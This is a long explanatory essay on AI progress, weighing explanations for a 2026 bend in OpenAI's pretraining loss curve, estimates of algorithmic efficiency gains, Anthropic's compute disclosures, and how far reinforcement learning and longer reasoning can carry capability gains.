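The LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks, in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI released about two years of ordinary progress within a few months. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centres kept growing. It then solved the problems with a model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, OpenAI could then do several larger runs in quick succession on hardware it already had. The gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 was about five or six months by gw's estimate, and outside estimates put a very large training run at three to four months, so the schedule is possible.

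gw considers this the explanation that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits other facts about the company. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had far more hardware than its known training runs needed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the decline only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level it had reached a year earlier. In its announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company also credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas. That wording comes from marketing, though, and would suit a recent discovery almost as well.

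If Toby Ord is right that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, one possible cause is a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch.

If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 with the old tokenizer. That would be an improvement of about 0.05 on GPT-4, rather than the 0.006 in OpenAI's figures. This error would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve too flat. It could not produce the later decline unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one with shorter tokens.

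The test sample is another possible source of error. OpenAI acknowledges that it is small, but random variation should matter less than in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same text and an unusually hard passage raises all the losses together. The greater risk is that the sample is unrepresentative. It consists entirely of code, which developers have increasingly emphasized in training, so loss on code could fall quickly while loss on other text barely changes.

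Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this objection on 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each underlying base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for tokenizer differences. The three losses were strongly correlated, so he doubts that OpenAI's use of code matters much.

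This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it. The models in Ivanov's sample range from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every kind of text better. Size alone could therefore produce a strong correlation, even if some developers had shifted much of their training towards code. OpenAI's data mixture may also have changed more than those of the developers in the sample.

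The remaining possibility is that pretraining methods did start to improve faster. Kaplan says that algorithms have improved so quickly in the past few years that total training compute has become a much worse guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the coding company Magic, reports a more than tenfold improvement in efficiency, measured by loss on held-out text that included Magic's own code and private code it had bought. By the same kind of measurement, Magic found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2.

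These gains make better methods a plausible part of the explanation, but they don't show that the improvement came in February 2026. If a new method had spread through the industry that winter, the curve for Anthropic's released models should bend too, and it barely does. A discovery that OpenAI kept to itself could explain the difference. So could gw's account, which is the most convincing of the three because it also explains why OpenAI's curve was so flat beforehand. Even then, better methods probably contributed, since two years of ordinary research includes finding them.

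### What would settle it?

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Better methods would make the 2026 models predict text better than older ones trained with the same compute. If the old and new models fell on a single curve, the extra compute would be enough to explain the decline. OpenAI could also publish the date each pretraining run finished. If failed or postponed releases caused the flat stretch, some of the improvement should appear earlier on a chart of those dates.

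OpenAI could test for an artefact relatively cheaply by running the same 13 base models on several kinds of private text and reporting loss per character, which does not depend on how a tokenizer divides the text. A bend that appeared only in code would support Ord.

Future releases will provide evidence even if OpenAI publishes none of this. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of 0.041 a year. If OpenAI has been catching up, the decline should eventually return to roughly that rate, and a released model would reach a loss of 0.70 around May 2028. At the post-February rate of 0.156 a year, a released model would reach 0.70 around April 2027. The internal model's loss of 0.732 is already halfway to 0.70, but that could mean either that the fast decline is continuing or that OpenAI has yet to release the last of its accumulated progress. OpenAI also says AI might bring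 many fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which would complicate the test.

### Why do the capability indices show no matching break?

If base models suddenly improved this much, finished models should have improved sharply too. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored ten points higher on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Neither is a reasoning model. If the same relation held in 2026, a 0.12 drop in loss would add more than 40 points. The top ECI score rose by only about 17 points between February and November, from 157 on Epoch AI's trend line to 174, and some of that rise may come from the shift in the scale. One pair of models is too few to establish a reliable conversion rate, but the gap is large.

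The indices did speed up, but not at the time of the bend in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company separately and finds that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both changes.

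METR also sees no break in early 2026, either in the ECI or in its own combined measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI). METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that a model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text and on how effectively it uses additional output tokens. A model that uses them well can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

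Pretraining loss measures only the first of these abilities. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. But the ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so both abilities raise a model's score. OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities to different degrees over time, and scores can rise steadily while each ability's contribution changes. Suppose better use of tokens added 12 ECI points in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, while in 2026 they added 4 and 10. The ECI would rise by 14 points in both years, even though pretraining's contribution had grown fivefold.

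Ivanov's sample provides independent evidence for the second ability. In it, ECI scores rise by 6.9 points a year even when the base model's loss stays the same, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improve. The weak point of METR's hypothesis is its timing. For the index to show no break, gains from the use of tokens had to slow down just as gains from pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount. That might happen if OpenAI's researchers moved their effort from token use to pretraining, but the hypothesis may instead depend on a coincidence.

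An artefact of a change in OpenAI's test would explain the missing break more simply, because the change would not affect anyone else's test. The relation between loss and ability may also be nonlinear, and a fall in loss from 0.88 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code may correspond to fewer ECI points than the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 suggests.

Evaluators could test METR's explanation by giving every OpenAI model since GPT-4 the same small allowance of output tokens. The models would have little room to reason, so their scores should depend mainly on the base model. If METR is right, those scores should have risen slowly until early 2026 and much faster since. A steady rise throughout would mean that extra tokens don't explain the gap.

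## Did the gains come from compute, from a breakthrough or from many small improvements?

More compute and better methods both lower a model's loss, so a drop in loss alone doesn't show how much each contributed. To separate them, researchers pick a loss or a test score and compare how much compute an old method and a new one need to reach it. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one needs 10²⁴, the new method is three times as efficient.

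Suppose training compute grows fourfold each year and better methods triple training efficiency. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. After three years, training compute has grown 64-fold and effective compute 1,728-fold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives compute log 4 / log 12, or 56%, and methods the other 44%. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, one year's extra compute alone would remove 22% of the reducible loss, and compute and methods together would remove 36%.

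The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of published models. It estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.83 a year. Compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period, so better methods account for 38% of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

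That estimate is a residual, meaning that any improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain is counted as the result of better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists measure productivity the same way. In both cases, any error in the rest of the model ends up in the residual. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of better methods and more compute. One later analysis suggests that correcting for this could shrink the estimate about tenfold. The choice of models matters too. Many people think Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used a lot of compute for their level of performance, so starting a comparison from them makes later progress look faster.

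### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

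They also compared the transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the earlier standard design, which reads text one token at a time. Together, all the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data, raised the explained gain to only about 76 times, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

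Most of the missing factor appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the scale. To reach a loss of 5.3, which takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needed 29 times as much as a transformer. They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, and separately calculated the gain at that scale from following the Chinchilla advice to train smaller models on more text.

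| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate, but it depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The table describes runs that use about 100,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the top two rows still accounted for most of the gain when they changed the gap between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, which might do better with more tuning.

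Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect and found it negligible. When they let the scaling exponents improve over time, the fitted rates of change were tiny and predictions got no better. But they used published models, and few developers trained a large LSTM, so their data may have barely shown the difference. The direct experiments are better evidence that transformers gain more from scale, though they are weak evidence for a figure as exact as 352.

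Neither study measured the effect of training data well. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times a year. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so a new model recipe did not need new data to work.

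This is consistent with the table because all the recipes compared already used transformers. It suggests that after the transformer arrived, publicly known progress came more from choosing and cleaning text than from redesigning networks. Patel and Han doubt that the ratio holds for the largest models, which have enough capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text. They also argue that model research mattered most by making large runs possible, for example by preventing instability during training. An efficiency figure measured on small runs doesn't include that contribution.

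Estimates for 2026 are much rougher. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains each year. If training compute also grew fourfold each year, methods would account for 62% of progress, which is consistent with the post's estimate. Neither that estimate nor the tenfold figure comes from a published measurement.

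### Methods that need scale

A scale-dependent algorithm is one whose benefit grows with training compute. It may do little in a small run, or even make the result worse. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design improves efficiency by 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Scaling laws show how this can happen. Suppose that reducible loss falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger than a. To match a new-method run of size C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(b/a), so

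efficiency gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

If a is 0.08 and b is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.25. A thousandfold increase in compute then makes the gain from the same invention 5.6 times larger, without any new discovery.

For methods like this, the question of whether compute or ideas deserve the credit has no unique answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case:

capability = T × min(A, T)

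Suppose training compute (T) and algorithm quality (A) are both 10, and capability is 100. Doubling A alone changes nothing, doubling T alone raises capability to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400. In this example, doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles capability only if there is enough compute to use them.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute, its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A steady historical rate of algorithmic progress may therefore partly reflect steady growth in compute, which they put at 4.1 times a year for notable models.

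If so, slower growth in compute would also slow the gains from methods. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and that they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small in the figures AI companies probably use. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain appears to be 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with its 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5 times. Comparing methods a year apart leaves much less room for distortion than comparing a transformer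 with a 2012 LSTM across a decade of growth in compute. Companies have the data for this calculation, and Davidson would like them to publish it.

### Four candidate breakthroughs

If past progress had depended on several breakthroughs, there would be less reason to expect AI to keep improving without a new one. Four changes could plausibly count as such breakthroughs.

The transformer is the strongest candidate for a breakthrough in efficiency. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at that year's compute levels, it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM, an advantage that growth in compute would have taken three years to match. Other estimates for that period range from 20 to 60 times. The ECI and time horizon data start too late to show whether measured ability also jumped. Most of the transformer's estimated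 352-fold advantage in 2023 depended on training runs far too large for anyone to attempt in 2017, so its eventual importance was hard to foresee from the experiments researchers could run then.

The Chinchilla rebalancing corrected a mistake in the 2020 scaling law, and researchers who trusted that law did not expect the correction. The 3.7-fold gain equals less than a year of growth in compute. That figure assumes developers had followed the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models. Gopher's developers did follow it, and under the corrected formula a well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute. That gain is too small to move performance far off its trend. The gain does grow with scale, because the old and new advice nearly agree for small models but diverge for larger ones.

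Mixture-of-experts models divide parts of the network into many smaller "experts" and send each token through only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without a matching increase in compute per token. Gundlach and colleagues take a twofold gain from earlier research, equal to about half a year of growth in compute, and assume it is the same at every scale. They note that newer versions, which add experts as models grow, might benefit more from scale. The idea dates from 1991, and Google researchers had tried it in very large LSTMs by 2017. Developers adopted it gradually, and no break in measured capabilities coincides with its adoption.

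Reasoning models are the only candidate for a breakthrough that shows a visible jump in measured ability. The cleanest comparison is between GPT-4o and o1, whose base models have the same pretraining loss. They score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to 机器之心. GPT-4.5, a larger base model that was not trained to reason, scores only 137. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 149 with almost the same loss as GPT-4o, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller jump. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had equal losses and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, and only 3.7 could reason at length. In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times more pretraining compute, although it made each answer more expensive.

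The dates fit this explanation less well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and a smaller acceleration in the time horizon to October. Such estimates can easily be off by a few months, but the April date leaves room for causes other than reasoning models.

Reasoning models were also partly foreseeable. Researchers had known since 2022 that models often do better when they write out intermediate steps. Epoch AI's analysis of scaling to 2030, published the month before o1's first release, used an estimate that such reasoning could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. But few outsiders anticipated how quickly reinforcement learning would make the method work.

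Of the four, the transformer and reasoning models come closest to the definition of a breakthrough, and they arrived about seven years apart. A forecast for the next few years could hold without another one, but if it extends the average rate of progress since 2012, that rate includes the gains from both.

### Small improvements seen up close

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives an unusually detailed record of ordinary progress. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text as quickly as possible, always on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. On average, each record was only 4.6% faster than the one before.

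METR classified every record by how original its main idea was. Shallow changes, such as updating a software library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together contributed a factor of about 21 to the 31-fold gain. Deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. By comparison, one contributor gained 30% just by switching to newly released software for attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another. One of the breakthroughs was Muon, a new way of calculating how to adjust a model's parameters, which was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both much larger models.

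Much of the speedup came from catching up with existing research. Ideas taken directly from that research gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ideas 3.0-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. Later contributors had less to borrow, and about a third of the records after the first 20 came from invented ideas. The record leaves out failed ideas. It also measures time, which can fall without any saving in FLOP when software uses the chips better. Gundlach uses the speedrun to study falling costs in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Gundlach and another analyst estimate that FLOP efficiency has improved about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year since OpenAI first trained GPT-2 in 2019.

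Magic used these speedruns to try out ideas with little compute and found that many of them stopped helping in larger models. It now tests each change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change only if the trend suggests it will help at full scale. Magic attributes its tenfold advantage over the leading open base models to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. On its private code, it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000.

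Magic's September 2026 recipe is 505 times as efficient as its recipe from late 2024. Fifty changes that each raised efficiency by about 13% would produce that gain. Almost all of it came during 2026, and part of it was catching up, because the early recipe was worse than those of the open models.

The size of Magic's lead also depends on the text. Its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 21-fold on mathematics papers and 120-fold on computer science papers. Magic deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news. A lower loss did not immediately produce a better finished model. After brief reinforcement learning, the Magic model that matched DeepSeek's on code solved 31% of a set of competition problems, whereas DeepSeek's finished model solved 65%. DeepSeek had presumably used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Magic's next model, with ten times the training compute, solved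 72%.

If one small company can make this much progress in two years, large gains don't have to come from a single breakthrough. Magic also needed its larger runs to learn which small improvements were real.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the most direct evidence about the size of single training runs. He wrote that the majority of Anthropic's 2026 Claude releases, some of which had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan added in an article the same day that "in many cases they used considerably less". backslashN reports that the count includes reinforcement learning.

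These models therefore used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4, it would have reached 10²⁶ FLOP around May 2024. Someone who judged these models by their training compute would have expected them to perform like models from two years earlier.

The largest models may be exceptions. Nesov names Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5, but he expects Opus 4.5 to 4.8 to fall below the line. That range includes Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours.

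The disclosure still surprised people who had estimated run sizes from hardware. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and he has halved his estimate of the hardware behind them, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, assuming 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% of their top speed. That may prove correct, but such calculations show what a company could have run, and Anthropic evidently often chose to run much less. Some of the uncertainty arises because chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and FLOP counts don't distinguish between them.

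Anthropic's expectations may have changed as well. In March 2025, it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ FLOP and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Anthropic could therefore have trained models with several times the compute of 3.7 Sonnet and stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

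McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent improvement, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their figures. If so, other frontier models, including OpenAI's and Google's, may have needed larger training runs to reach the same ability.

Kaplan goes further, according to 机器之心, and says that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of it.

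These statements are compatible because a run's FLOP count leaves out much of the compute behind a model. If a developer trains a small model on text written by a larger one, the small model benefits from the compute used to train the larger one, but its FLOP count doesn't include that compute. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from Mythos in this way. The count also leaves out the experiments used to develop the training method, which helps explain how Anthropic's spending on compute could grow so much faster than the size of its training runs.

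Forecasts based on the largest single training run can underestimate progress if developers turn extra hardware into better methods and data, as Anthropic seems to have done. A forecaster can also overestimate progress by assuming that a developer will train a much larger model just because it could. A company's total compute for research and training is a better input, although outsiders can only estimate it, and nobody has published a scaling law that links it to ability.

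Developers still plan larger training runs. Nesov expects the pretraining run that Anthropic postponed to January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. He had previously expected 6 × 10²⁷, counted in less demanding 8-bit operations, but the new figure is still at least 15 times what most of this year's Claude models took.

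## How far can reinforcement learning and longer reasoning carry the gains?

Developers can use extra compute to make a model more capable through a larger pretraining run, through reinforcement learning (RL), or by letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers. The last two go together, because RL on problems with checkable answers teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning.

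### How the training works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure for mathematics. For each update, the model receives 48 problems and makes 16 attempts at each. An attempt consists of up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution. Software compares the answer with the known one and gives the attempt a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then calculates

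advantage = reward − average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues therefore drop a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

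The reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody has to judge the individual steps. Checking a calculation or abandoning a dead end makes a right answer more likely, so these habits are more common in rewarded attempts, and training strengthens them. They also use more tokens, and attempts can become so long that training becomes slow and unstable. To prevent this, Khatri and colleagues interrupt the longest attempts with a sentence saying that time is up.

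RL works best on things a model already does occasionally. If the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of containing at least one right answer. If it succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, the chance falls to 1.6%, and nearly all the compute spent on the problem is wasted. A better base model therefore gives RL more problems it can learn from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied this with models that learned chess first from human games and then through RL. Extra pretraining consistently raised the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed.

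### Gains at equal pretraining loss

The clearest evidence for the size of the effect comes from comparing models whose base models predict text about equally well. 机器之心 reports figures that Kaplan published, with ability measured on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
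| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 15.5 points higher, more than a year of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Most of the gain among the Claude models also came with reasoning, in 3.7 Sonnet, while the smaller gain between 3.5 and 3.6 came from other improvements after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound.

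These comparisons combine two effects, since the reasoning models had both more RL and more tokens per answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord separated the effects for Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet by comparing their scores at different answer lengths. RL raised the score somewhat even at equal length, but most of the gain came from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long, which RL had taught the model to use.

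Ivanov gives a broader estimate for open-weight models. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rise 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variation in scores.

That 52% covers everything except better text prediction, so RL accounts for only part of it. Developers of open models can also train on reasoning generated by stronger models, as Nvidia did with DeepSeek-R1's output and Microsoft did with o3-mini's. A company at the frontier has no stronger outside model to copy, and Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to frontier companies.

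### Do the returns level off?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with RL compute. For a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, an S-shaped curve fitted best:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of new problems the model solves after training with RL compute C. R₀ is its starting level, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 in one set of runs with ScaleRL, the best recipe tested. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute centred on C_mid takes the model from 9% to 91% of its possible gain. The next tenfold increase adds only the last 9%.

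The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The curve's ceiling was 61% of problems solved, and this estimate varied by about two percentage points when smaller runs were repeated.

The ceiling is specific to one model and one recipe, and several changes raised it. In an earlier version of the recipe, doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, needed only a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute to overtake it and was heading for a much higher ceiling. A developer whose RL run has levelled off can therefore still get better results by starting again from a better base model, so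 RL is a poor substitute for pretraining over the long run.

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes gains that did not level off over thousands of training steps. They stayed log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. The model started RL without having seen any examples of written-out reasoning, and it reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. Only three points remain, so the curve must flatten soon, but flattening caused by the test's maximum score would be little evidence of the model's limits.

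The two findings are compatible because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared both formulas and found that each fitted the observed runs almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the compute most researchers can afford. In mathematics, extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit; in coding and planning, they were less reliable. A twofold extrapolation doesn't cover the next tenfold increase in compute, and it is much shorter than the 300-fold extrapolation reported for pretraining.

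OpenAI's published curves are less steep than ScaleRL's. According to Ord, scores on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI may have changed its problems and methods between the two models, in which case the points lie on several curves, each with its own ceiling.

### Was it a one-time boost?

RL compute could grow very quickly at first because it started so low. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek spent about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million, on RL for its R1 model, roughly 20% of what it had spent on pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put the share at only 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI believes this refers to the RL stage.

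The table shows why such growth was cheap and why it could not stay cheap. It counts pretraining as 1.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 82% |
| 10 | 11.00 | 450% |

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. If the total grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase in RL compute takes 20 months instead of four. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, scaling RL then contributes to progress at a fifth of the earlier rate. Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with pretraining within a year or so, and thought progress in reasoning models might slow afterwards. In November 2025, Ord wrote that xAI seemed to have reached this point with Grok 4 and that the other leading developers were probably close. He expected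 one or two more jumps from scaling RL by 10 or 100 times, after which the cheap gains would end.

Ord also argues that scaling up RL compute improves performance only slightly. In the charts OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute. Using earlier estimates of how inference trades off against pretraining, he calculates that a gain equal to the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more RL compute.

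Part of the reason is that RL provides little information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens to get it, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. Ord estimates that pretraining provides more than 10,000 times as much information per FLOP.

The 10,000-fold exchange rate is the weak part of this argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the rate depends on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbered axes. The slope can also change with the training method. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as a widely used older method. If OpenAI doubled its slope in the same way, 100 times more RL would match the gain from 100 times more inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economise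 on RL when RL was a small part of its costs.

Progress did not slow during 2026, as it should have if RL had given only a one-time boost. Epoch AI's ECI trend for reasoning models stayed straight until June, and the leading models released in November scored above it. This evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because faster progress in pretraining could have hidden a slowdown in RL.

Anthropic's models provide a better test. Between June and August 2026, their AECI score rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 to 174.6 for Fable 5.1, while pretraining loss barely moved, from 0.250 to 0.248. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, AECI had risen by about one point for each 0.001 fall in loss. Even if better pretraining caused all of that earlier rise, the lower loss would explain only about two of the 4.7 points Fable 5.1 gained. At least at Anthropic, later stages of training were still producing rapid gains almost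 two years after o1.

The arithmetic of the one-time boost is sound, but the predicted slowdown had not arrived by the end of 2026. RL may not yet have caught up with pretraining at these companies, and the slowdown could still come. Or better problems and methods may have replaced growth in compute. The second explanation fits Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, although the company did not say how much of that was RL.

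### The cost of thinking longer

Training is a one-off expense, but a developer pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. If output costs $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent, and reasoning that makes the output 30 times as long raises that to 30 cents. Ord notes that the first reasoning models added perhaps 1% to the cost of training but could multiply the cost of use by 30, and that their developers already spent more on running models than on training them. He also regards longer reasoning as a different kind of progress, because it gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

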